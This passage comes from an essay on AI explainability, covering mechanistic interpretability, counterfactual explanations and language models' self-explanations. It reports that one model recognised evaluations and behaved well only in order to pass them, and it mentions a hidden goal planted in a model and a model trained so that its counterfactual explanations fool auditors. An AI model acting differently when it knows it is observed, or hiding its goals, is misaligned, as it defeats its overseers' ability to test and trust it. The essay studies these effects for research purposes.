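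Labarta and colleagues are careful about how much this proves. Both faults were visible in the pictures, every participant succeeded, and there was no comparison group. The participants also corrected individual images rather than the model. Three of them pointed out that a fix for one image might not work on others, and three worried about side effects. These worries are reasonable, because removing a "woman" component may correct a job title but also make the model worse at recognising women.

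The list of components can still lead directly to a repair. Labarta and colleagues show a skin-lesion model that misclassifies a melanoma when someone lays the word "regular" over the image. The component that contributes most to the mistake responds to text, and removing it restores the correct diagnosis. This finding passes Kieras and Bovair's test, because anyone who knows that the component responds to text, and that text should not affect the diagnosis, can infer that removing it should help.

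### Useful tools and understanding

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. This repaired the test without repairing the model, and it gave Anthropic a much better idea of what it was about to release.

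*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses this case as its main example. In it, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey's team got its best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, but it was enough for this purpose.

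Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct a model's activations. They now think using this measure was a mistake, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what it would be useful for. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. Their prediction that classifiers built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. But the autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

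They therefore recommend tying every project to a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for one expected with future models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and move to complicated ones only when those fail. A proxy task can be about understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

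Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main objection is that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning, just as a software bug can return if someone only changed settings until it went away. People who know why a method works are more likely to notice when its assumptions don't hold for a new model. Gao also thinks that understanding can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behavior, such as that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

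Gao cites small models trained from scratch to have few connections as evidence that this is feasible. Some behaviours of these models depend on only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a circuit found in 2022 for a behaviour of similar complexity had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The newer models were built to be easier to read, so the comparison overstates how well the method works, as Gao partly concedes. A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, arguing that nobody could hold that much detail in mind or rule out some hidden structure that would make the explanation wrong.

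Other critics defend research that has no task in view. David Bau answered Nanda at a workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which draws on the history of Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad and colleagues summarise his position, we do not yet know which techniques will lead to something people can act on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before working them out.

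The Sonnet repair shows that a tool can be useful without bringing much understanding. Subtracting a direction is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so the resulting increase in misaligned behaviour gives some causal information. But it does not explain how the model recognises a test or why recognising one changes what it does. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether steering has removed the awareness or changed the model's behaviour in some other way. A better account of the mechanism would help to settle this, whereas the size of the effect does not.

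Kieras and Bovair's results partly support both sides. Nanda's side can point out that a shallow, fictional device model was enough, and that what mattered was whether people could draw the right conclusions from it. Gao's side can point out that the device model helped much more when a component had failed than on one of the normal procedures. A week after training, the rote group got 95% of trials right on that normal procedure and the device model group got 99%. When the secondary accumulator had failed, the figures were 63% and 100%. An experimenter who had tested only that normal procedure would have concluded that the device model barely helped. Proxy tasks carry the same risk if they mostly test a method under the conditions in which it was developed.

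### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London makes a broader case for relying on results. He argues that medicine has never required the kind of explanation people now demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise patients' moods without a settled explanation for its effect. Theories about how treatments work have also often been wrong. London concludes that it is more important to verify that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use than to explain how it reaches its answers. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain could harm its patients.

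The use of lithium is a strong argument that a doctor can decide whether to rely on a system without knowing its mechanism. Lithium is dangerous in slightly too large a dose, so doctors measure the level in the patient's blood. They know what the drug is for, how to tell when something is wrong and how to correct it, which is most of what an operational explanation contains. They can use all of this without knowing how lithium works.

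One reply is that a good drug trial shows what happens when doctors give the drug, while a test of a model's accuracy on past records shows only that its predictions match what happened under the treatment patients were already getting. The system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk could have passed such a test and still been dangerous to follow. London's comparison therefore works best for AI systems that researchers have tested in use, by comparing patients' outcomes with and without them.

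Drugs also stay the same. Aspirin contains the same active molecule as it did a century ago, so old trials are still informative. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, and each new version needs new tests. Someone who knows why the old version worked has a better idea of what to test.

The argument also doesn't cover people who want to change a system or build a better one. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that are involved in pain and inflammation but also protect the stomach. Drug companies later used what researchers had learned about this mechanism to design painkillers meant to be easier on the stomach. They could hardly have done so knowing only that aspirin relieves headaches. A trial found that one of the new drugs, rofecoxib, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and its manufacturer withdrew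 it in 2004.

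## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

The clerk who re-entered A's application with a debt of 11, then of 10, was searching for a counterfactual explanation by hand. That is easy with two inputs and round numbers, but a model with fifty inputs has too many combinations of changes to try. Wachter and colleagues therefore wrote the task as a formula that a computer can minimise with the same methods used to train models.

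To find a counterfactual, a program does the reverse of training. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input until the output is the wanted one, while staying as near as possible to the original input. It looks for the altered input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, A's income of 40 and debt of 12, and x′ is the altered input. The model's output for x′ is f(x′), and y′ is the wanted output, a score of 30. The squared term penalizes missing that score, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. In practice, the program solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

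The distance has to put income and debt on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. Suppose five past applicants had debts of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 20. The median debt is 12, and the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 8, so the MAD for debt is 2. Suppose also that the MAD for income is 10.

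A's score reaches 30 if income rises from 40 to 45 or if debt falls from 12 to 10. The income change has a distance of 5/10 = 0.5 and the debt change a distance of 2/2 = 1, so the program returns the income change. It approaches this answer in steps as λ increases. With λ at 0.01, it stops at an income of 43.75 and a score of 27.5, because raising income further would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. With λ at 0.1, it stops at an income of 44.875 and a score of 29.75. The score never reaches 30 this way, and the lender refuses anyone below 30, so a practical program should aim slightly above the threshold.

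### How the distance changes the answer

Suppose the lender measures spread on five other applicants, with debts of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 30. The middle value is still 12, but the spread is 5, so cutting A's debt by 2 has a distance of only 0.4.

| Spread of debts | Distance of income 40 → 45 | Distance of debt 12 → 10 | Counterfactual A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | income of 45 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either one |
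| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | debt of 10 |

A's application and the model stay the same, and both counterfactuals remain true. Whether A is told about income or debt depends only on which past applicants are used.

The distance formula also affects which changes the program suggests. Adding up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues do, tends to leave most features unchanged. If the program squared each scaled change before adding, it would make a small change to every feature. With spreads of 10 and 2, it would give A an income of 44 and a debt of 11.6. These values also score exactly 30, but they are harder to remember and plan for.

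Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure can matter, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, different distance measures gave very different answers.

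| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's real figures | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Nearest by squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Nearest by squared changes, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Nearest by absolute changes, scaled | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at 4, so nobody could have an 8.4. The program returned it because grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible rise added little to the unscaled distance. For the two black students in the examples, the nearest input also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

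### Further requirements

Later methods mostly take the same approach. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes how researchers specify the properties they want a counterfactual to have, combine them into one quantity and search for the input that minimises it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists the properties that researchers have proposed. Besides being near the original, a counterfactual should change few features, and its new values should be plausible, that is, similar to those in the training data. It should also respect known causal relations. For example, if it adds five years of work experience, it should also add five years to the person's age. If a program gives several counterfactuals, they should differ from one another. A could then learn about both income and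 debt, and the choice of spread would matter less.

The most useful requirement for A is probably that the program change only what A can change. If A has no prospect of a pay rise, the program can hold income at 40 and return a debt of 10. But sometimes no allowed change is enough, and the program has nothing to return. Someone with an income of 28 and a debt of 8 scores 16, and would score no more than 28 even after clearing the whole debt.

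Requirements can also conflict with the purpose of an explanation. Some researchers call a counterfactual fair only if it doesn't mention protected features such as race. A program that followed this rule would have left race out of the black students' counterfactuals and so hidden the network's bias.

### Adversarial, unstable and manipulated answers

Programs for finding the smallest change that alters a model's output were built to fool image classifiers before anyone proposed using them for explanations. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest change to an image that will make a classifier label it differently, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". Such programs usually make tiny changes to many pixels. The changed image looks the same as the original to a person, so people can't tell from it what the classifier responded to.

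Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. The grade average of 8.4 is a similar failure, though much easier to spot. A counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as close to the original one, and they thought researchers needed a better way to describe the range of real images before counterfactuals for images could be relied on.

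The answers can also be unstable. If the spread of debts is close to 4, a few new applicants could move it from 3.9 to 4.1 and switch A's counterfactual from income to debt. With neural networks, the search can also settle on an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the other results as alternatives. Two people with identical applications could still get different answers if their searches start from different random inputs.

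Anyone who controls the search can exploit this freedom. A lender that wanted to avoid arguments about how it treats debt could measure spread on applicants with very similar debts, so that the nearest counterfactual almost always changed income rather than debt. Every counterfactual it gave would still be true. In 2021 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's developer can go further by training the model so that the search finds much easier changes for a favoured group when a small planted alteration is added to their data. An auditor who ran the search on unaltered data would see no unfairness. Auditors therefore need to check how the lender chose each counterfactual from all the others, as well as whether it changes the decision.

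### Five types of counterfactual

Even without manipulation, people can easily think a counterfactual guarantees more than it does. In work presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual by what each guarantees. Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

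| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A *necessary reason* is a part of the input without which the decision would have been different. A *sufficient reason* is something whose presence would have made the decision different. Either kind can be global, applying to every input with that decision, or local, applying to one input. Local sufficient reasons can be "sceptical" or "credulous".

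| Type | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No input without this value gets the decision | The program never picks the beach unless it is hot |
| Local necessary | Any other value here would change this decision | For a climber on a mild day, any other weather rules out the mountain |
| Global sufficient | No input with this value gets the decision | The program never takes a reader to the mountain |
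| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values this input lacks | For a reader on a freezing day, hot weather would rule out the cinema, whatever the friend liked |
| Credulous sufficient | This value would change the decision if the rest of the input stayed the same | For the same reader, a love of skiing would change the cinema to the mountain, but on a mild day it would not |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that all methods that return the nearest input with a different output produce credulous sufficient reasons, the weakest of the five types. A's counterfactuals are of this type. A debt of 10 is enough for A, but someone with the same debt and an income of 30 would score only 10.

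Every input has a global sufficient reason, which gives a stronger guarantee, but that reason may have to repeat values the input already has. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can give everyone the same guarantee using only new values. They define nine desirable properties and identify seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy. All seven include the requirement that every input have an explanation.

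One of the combinations is easy to check with a lender that approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes. The lender refuses an applicant who ticks neither. Ticking either box would lead to approval, but only if the other stayed blank. Ticking the first box and leaving the second blank is a global sufficient reason, but half of it describes the form as it already is. Neither tick guarantees approval by itself, because ticking both boxes leads to refusal. A method that requires the guarantee and offers only new values therefore returns no explanation for this applicant. Necessary reasons can be missing too. For the reader on a freezing day, there is no part of the input for which every alternative would avoid the cinema.

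Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best where they exist, because people like short explanations and one necessary reason covers many possible changes. Necessary reasons work well for features with a few distinct values, like the weather, but much less so for amounts of money. A's refusal has no necessary reason, because the lender would also have refused A with a debt of 11 or 13.

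A stronger sufficient reason may exist for A, but it requires a higher income. If the lender accepts no applications with debts above 20, an income of 65 guarantees approval at any debt the lender accepts, since even a debt of 20 would leave a score of 65 − 35 = 30. The ordinary counterfactual requires an income of just 45, but it holds only while A's debt stays at 12.

### Counterfactuals for prompts

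A language model turns a prompt into a page of text that may differ each time, while a lender's model turns a few numbers into one decision. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt the method to language models by looking for the parts of a prompt that give the output some characteristic, such as being toxic or leaning to the political right.

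Open-ended text has no single output to flip, so researchers use a second model to classify the text for the characteristic they want to explain, such as toxicity. They divide the prompt into words, or into sentences if it is long, and remove a part by replacing it with underscores. Because the same prompt can produce both toxic and harmless text, they run it many times and look for changes that would bring the average toxicity score or the rate of toxic outputs below a chosen threshold.

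The program masks each word in turn and runs the prompt again. Any word whose removal brings the result below the threshold is an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first. In one example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their sentiment was mostly negative. Without "horrible" in the prompt, the average sentiment became positive, although quite a few of the stories were still gloomy.

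Other results are less intuitive. Two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, each wrote news stories from a headline in which RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after a "Democrat plant" accusation. The classifier labeled eight out of ten stories from each model as right-leaning. Masking "Trump" in the headline reduced OLMo's count to zero, but masking the word "to" also reduced it, to one. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" reduced the count to three, and so did masking "accusation" and "after" together.

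Ten runs is a small sample. A model that produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time would, by chance, produce three or fewer in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs, and testing each word of a ten-word headline creates ten opportunities for such a result. The drop from eight to one when "to" is masked is too large to dismiss as chance, so the word probably does affect OLMo's output, but perhaps only because masking it disrupts the sentence.

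Goethals and colleagues therefore tested the 20 words most often responsible for right-leaning stories in 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories from these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms reduced the rate to 31.4%. These results are good evidence that the method finds words with a real and fairly general effect. A similar test for toxicity was less convincing. New prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the prompts that had most often led to toxic text.

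Counterfactual explanations are harder to compute for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the usual definition doesn't apply to these agents, because an agent's action depends on its goals and plans over a sequence of steps as well as on its current input.

### Counterfactuals that language models give about themselves

With a language model, a user can skip the search and ask the model what change to the input would have changed its answer. The reply may be wrong, but anyone can test it by giving the altered input to the same model in a new conversation.

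Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to edit questions from six datasets so that the models' own answers would change. When the models rewrote film reviews to reverse their verdicts, the verdict changed as intended between 42% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. With school maths problems, the models had to edit the problem so that their answer would become a particular number, and they succeeded at most 13% of the time. For example, a Llama model correctly calculated the weight of a box of sweets as 16 pounds. When asked to edit the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed a 2 to a 3, which made the correct answer 22. Given the edited problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

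The maths task is partly a test of arithmetic, since reaching an exact number is much harder than reversing a yes or no. The new conversation is essential. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, one Mistral model's success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because that exchange contained the answer the model was supposed to give.

A counterfactual that changes the answer can still be a poor one. For example, "You would have got the loan with an income of a million" is true of A but almost useless. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using three prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run a model on all of them and find the nearest true counterfactual. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3.

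When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed their answer, but it altered the input much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals changed its answer, but they overshot the nearest effective one by an average of 16% of the full range of inputs when predicting incomes, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would have made it value a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time.

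When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small, like advising A to reduce a debt of 12 to 11.5. On the income task, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time when asked to keep changes small and 3% of the time when not.

Difficulty measuring distance did not cause the problem, because o3 picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found no attempt to predict its own answers; it reasoned as if the question were about some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

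Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from two families released in 2024, on classifying film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's own answer.

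| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LLaMA-3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | LLaMA-3 | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen-2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. These figures do not contradict the earlier results about overshooting, because nobody can list every possible film review to find the nearest one that would have worked. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the decisive words before editing them. The edits became smaller and more often fell on words that human readers had marked as important, but they did not change the models' answers any more reliably.

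Models may have more self-knowledge than they show when asked to construct a counterfactual. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain their answers in ordinary prose. Other models then used each explanation to predict how the model that wrote it would answer a similar question. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some self-knowledge that an outsider lacks.

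But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

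## Whether a counterfactual explains the model

GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice about the car misled readers because it suggested a rule that the model did not follow. A true counterfactual can mislead people in the same way. "The lender would have approved you with a debt of 10" is about a single application, but most people will conclude from it that the lender generally prefers smaller debts. How well the counterfactual explains the model depends on whether that conclusion is correct.

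It also depends on what one expects of a middle layer between mechanism and instruction, because the phrase can mean three things.

### Three senses of "middle layer"

Counterfactuals might fall between instructions and mechanisms in *detail*, meaning that a counterfactual rules out more ways the model could work than an instruction does, and fewer than a mechanism does. This condition is easy to meet. "Pay off £2,000" is compatible with any model, whereas A's counterfactual about debt rules out every model that ignores debt. But a counterfactual could meet the condition and still give no idea how the model treats anybody else.

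Counterfactuals might suit an audience in the middle, people who can't use a mechanism but need more than an instruction, such as loan officers and auditors. Dhar and colleagues had something like this in mind when they matched counterfactuals to everyone except developers. This works only if these people can draw correct conclusions from a counterfactual without knowing the mechanism behind it. Even a careful reader will fail if the counterfactual leaves out information the conclusion depends on.

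Or counterfactuals might be a step in turning mechanistic knowledge into action. An engineer works out from the formulas that a debt of 10 would have been enough, and A repays enough to bring the debt down to 10. For this to work, the mechanism has to determine which counterfactuals are true, and A has to be able to change the input as the counterfactual describes, which depends more on A's circumstances than on the model.

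### A broken window and the mass of the Earth

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose argument Rabiza takes up, thinks a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a correct generalisation. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and we say the window would have survived if the ball had been slower. Buijsman thinks this explains the breakage only because it suggests that glass breaks above a certain speed of impact. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much more massive, because the ball would have hit the ground first, but someone who knows nothing about gravity learns very little from that. Both counterfactuals are true and have the same form, so the difference must be in the generalisation the listener can supply.

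A search for the nearest counterfactual rules out irrelevant changes, such as a change to the mass of the Earth, but the small changes it finds can be unhelpful too. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. These results don't show whether the classifier responds to those particular pixels, to yellow shovels or to any picture that is mostly yellow. Buijsman thinks a rule about mostly yellow pictures would explain more than a rule about particular pixels, because it would probably be right about more pictures.

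Buijsman's requirement comes from Woodward's definition of explanation, in which the generalisation and the changed case are separate components. A method can fail to meet this requirement even if it provides a rule along with its counterfactuals. LORE, for example, might give the rule that the model refuses clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and the counterfactual that an income above 900 would bring approval, but neither covers an income of 850.

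### Applicant B

The lender's model shows how a wrong generalisation can cost someone money. Applicant B has an income of 28 and a debt of 2. A fifth of 28 is 5.6, which is more than B owes, so h is 0, the score is 28 and the lender refuses. A has told B that the lender would have accepted A with a debt of 10 instead of 12. B concludes that the lender wants people to owe less, pays off the whole £2,000 and applies again. The score is still 28, and B needed an income of 30 to be accepted.

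A's other counterfactual could also mislead B. A gains two points for each extra thousand of income, so B, who is two points short, might aim for an income of 29. But A gets the second point only because a higher income reduces A's excess debt, and B has no excess debt. With an income of 29, B would score 29, still one point short.

Everything A told B was true. B could have asked the lender for a separate counterfactual and received the right figure, so counterfactuals can still work well as advice. But B would have needed a separate one because A's counterfactual did not explain how the model treats applicants.

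White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, make a similar argument about a single applicant. They ask us to imagine physicists who collected counterfactual statements and never looked for the equation behind them. In their loan example, a bank refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved him at $35,000. The model might ignore his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is compatible with both possibilities.

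White and d'Avila Garcez's own method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one case and compares the equation's predictions with actual counterfactuals. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's record to "married" raised this to 0.57. CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, and the user can see this error of 0.04. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that these equations may be too complicated for a bank's customers, who may only want to know which features mattered most. This complicates the idea of a middle layer in audience, because if data scientists get the equation and customers get only the counterfactuals, customers lose the part that would have saved B from a mistake.

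### What counterfactuals reveal about causes

*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) gives counterfactuals more credit. It responds to a review by Chou and colleagues that doubted whether counterfactuals reveal causes at all. In Woodward's theory, an explanation needs a generalisation, but a cause only has to be something that would change the outcome if one changed it and held everything else fixed. By this standard, any counterfactual that reverses a decision identifies a real cause. If it changes several features, they are a cause together. A's counterfactual therefore gives A some causal information, namely that the debt was a cause of the refusal.

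But it may not give A all the causes. In Baron's example, Alex suspects that a bank's model refused a loan partly because of race, but the bank has chosen its distance measure so that counterfactuals never mention race. Alex therefore can't tell whether there are grounds for a complaint. An honest bank's counterfactuals can also omit a cause, because a search for the nearest change can miss any feature that matters only at more distant values.

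Baron therefore proposes a mixed strategy of giving people two lists. One is a complete list of causes, including every feature that could have reversed the decision alone and every group of features that could have reversed it together. The other contains ordinary counterfactuals that the person could act on. The list of causes helps people understand and contest a decision, and the counterfactuals help them get a better one. Baron's applicant Sara would have got her loan if she had earned 4,000 more, had 4,000 more in savings, or been six years younger. Her age should be on the list of causes because she may want to object to it, but it doesn't help her as advice because she can't change it.

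The list of causes would include both income and debt for A, but only income for B, because no level of debt would have led to approval at B's income. With that list, B would have known to keep the £2,000.

The list could take a lot of computation to produce. Twenty features form more than a million possible groups, and each group has many combinations of values to try. Baron leaves it open whether this is feasible. Baron's definition is also too broad. It counts a feature as part of a cause if the feature is not a cause alone but is one in combination with others. Taken literally, this would include A's shoe size, if the form asked for it, because changing shoe size and income together could reverse the decision. The definition should exclude any feature that a group does not need in order to reverse the decision.

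Baron's reply is compatible with Buijsman's argument, because knowing which features caused a decision is different from knowing how the decision varies with them. On the day of the refusal, the two lists together would help B, who would learn that income was the only cause and that an income of 30 would be enough. But suppose B takes out a £6,000 car loan while waiting for a pay rise. With an income of 30 and a debt of 8, B has an excess debt of 2 and a score of 20. The list of causes would have encouraged this mistake because it did not count debt as a cause.

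### Whether a mechanism fills the gap

Rabiza thinks mechanistic explanations can supply the missing generalisation. People who know a mechanism know rules that hold for many inputs, so they can answer the what-if questions that Buijsman cares about. They can also explore new questions, for instance by removing part of a network and seeing what changes.

This is true of the lender's model, because its two formulas determine what would have happened to A with less debt and to B with more income or a car loan. But the inference doesn't work in reverse. The table compares three lenders that approve at a score of 30. The first is A's lender, the second is the one that gives every applicant the same score as A's lender but by another method, and the third is new.

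| | First lender: income − 5h | Second lender: the lower of income and (2 × income − 5 × debt) | Third lender: 2 × income − 5 × debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's application | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A with a debt of 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A with an income of 45 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B's application | 28 | 28 | 46 |
| A's application after an engineer halves the 5 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Both of A's counterfactuals are true at all three lenders. Only the third lender would approve B, so B's application distinguishes it from the other two, but no application can distinguish the first lender from the second. Even a complete list of counterfactuals about inputs would therefore not determine the mechanism or the effect of halving the 5.

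The counterfactuals follow from a known mechanism but do not determine it. The idea of a step from mechanism to action requires this asymmetry. People don't necessarily need the mechanism to get the generalisation, because the second lender's formula also correctly describes the first lender's scores, and a clerk could find it by rerunning enough applications. The formula is a better candidate than any single counterfactual for the middle layer of detail, because it covers every applicant and still leaves out the internals.

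Some useful generalisations cover many models at once. Buijsman discusses an image classifier that recognised a fish called the tench by looking for human fingers, because anglers like to be photographed holding one. This happens because a model will often learn to use an irrelevant feature if it reliably accompanies the right answer in the training data. The same generalisation explains a hiring system that has learned to reject women. A developer can act on it by adding pictures of tench without fingers, and doesn't need to know anything about the network's circuits.

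Rabiza's claim is harder to apply to large networks, where researchers usually know only fragments of the mechanism. Rabiza also accepts that people without a technical background may not understand descriptions of a network's parts, and wants studies of how different audiences interpret them.

### True statements that distort

Other philosophers ask how much an explanation can leave out or misrepresent before it becomes deceptive. Scientists often distort things on purpose, a practice philosophers call idealisation. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, which is harmless at low pressure, where the interactions make almost no difference. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The modellers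 later dropped this assumption because it led them to attribute too much of the pollution to farms.

Defenders of counterfactuals sometimes say that counterfactuals cannot be false, because they come from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that choosing a few counterfactuals out of many is also a kind of idealisation, since it relies on a judgement about which differences matter. One test Sullivan suggests is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the decision stays the same.

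With two inputs, we can run a version of this test by letting the unmentioned input take any value. B's counterfactual, an income of 30, passes because the lender would refuse B at B's current income whatever the debt. A's counterfactual, a debt of 10, fails because a higher income would also have reversed the decision. It therefore leaves out part of why the lender refused A, but as advice it omits nothing useful to someone who has no prospect of a pay rise.

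Sullivan thinks counterfactual methods often go wrong by confusing explanation with recourse. A counterfactual meant to explain the model has to match the model, and can ignore how income and debt affect each other in real life if the model ignores it too. A counterfactual meant for recourse has to match the world. It may leave out race even if race was the main reason for the decision, but only if the person knows that it is a recommendation and not an explanation of the model's decision. A single counterfactual could serve both purposes, though probably not when the main reason for the decision is something nobody can change.

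Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, is more tolerant of distortion. Babic, Cohen and others complain that LIME's simple models do not match the originals, and Fleisher replies that good scientific models do not match the world exactly either. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and there are infinitely many of them. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would obscure the pattern biologists are looking for, that sharing pays off in the long run if other bats return the favour. Fleisher thinks LIME's simple models can help in the same way. LIME ignores features that would matter only if they changed a great deal, which suits people who want to know what a small change would do.

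Fleisher mentions counterfactual methods only briefly, as a promising line of research, but this argument applies to nearest counterfactuals too. It also has an obvious gap, because Alex could not change race but still needs to know whether race mattered. Fleisher defends what these methods could achieve in principle, and admits that they currently often give conflicting explanations and that people can manipulate them. Sullivan objects that having the aims of a good idealisation is not enough, and cites tests in which the best method of LIME's general type matched the original model only about 85% of the time.

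Sullivan's approach seems more useful for judging counterfactuals. Fleisher mainly defends explanations against the charge that they are inaccurate, but A's counterfactuals were perfectly accurate and would still have misled B.

### Causes or calculations

All these arguments treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, now thinks that this is strictly speaking a mistake. When a computer runs the lender's model, there are causes and effects on the chip, but people who ask why the model refused A are asking about a function that would give the same score on any machine that ran it correctly, and a function is a mathematical object. Páez used a similar premise to argue that networks have mechanisms only by analogy. Buijsman concludes, more mildly, that explanations of models are mathematical and not causal, but that the output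 still depends on the input and we can still ask what score a debt of 10 would give. The easiest way to find out is to run the program, as the clerk did, provided it has no bugs.

If explanations don't have to cite causes, the problem of the flagpole and its shadow returns. If a debt of 10 would have meant a score of 30, it is unclear why a score of 30 would not also have meant a debt of 10. Some philosophers reply that a score of 30 does not settle what the debt would have been, since that score could also have come from an income of 45. Buijsman points out that counterfactual methods undermine this reply, because once the lender has chosen a distance measure, there is normally one nearest application with a score of 30.

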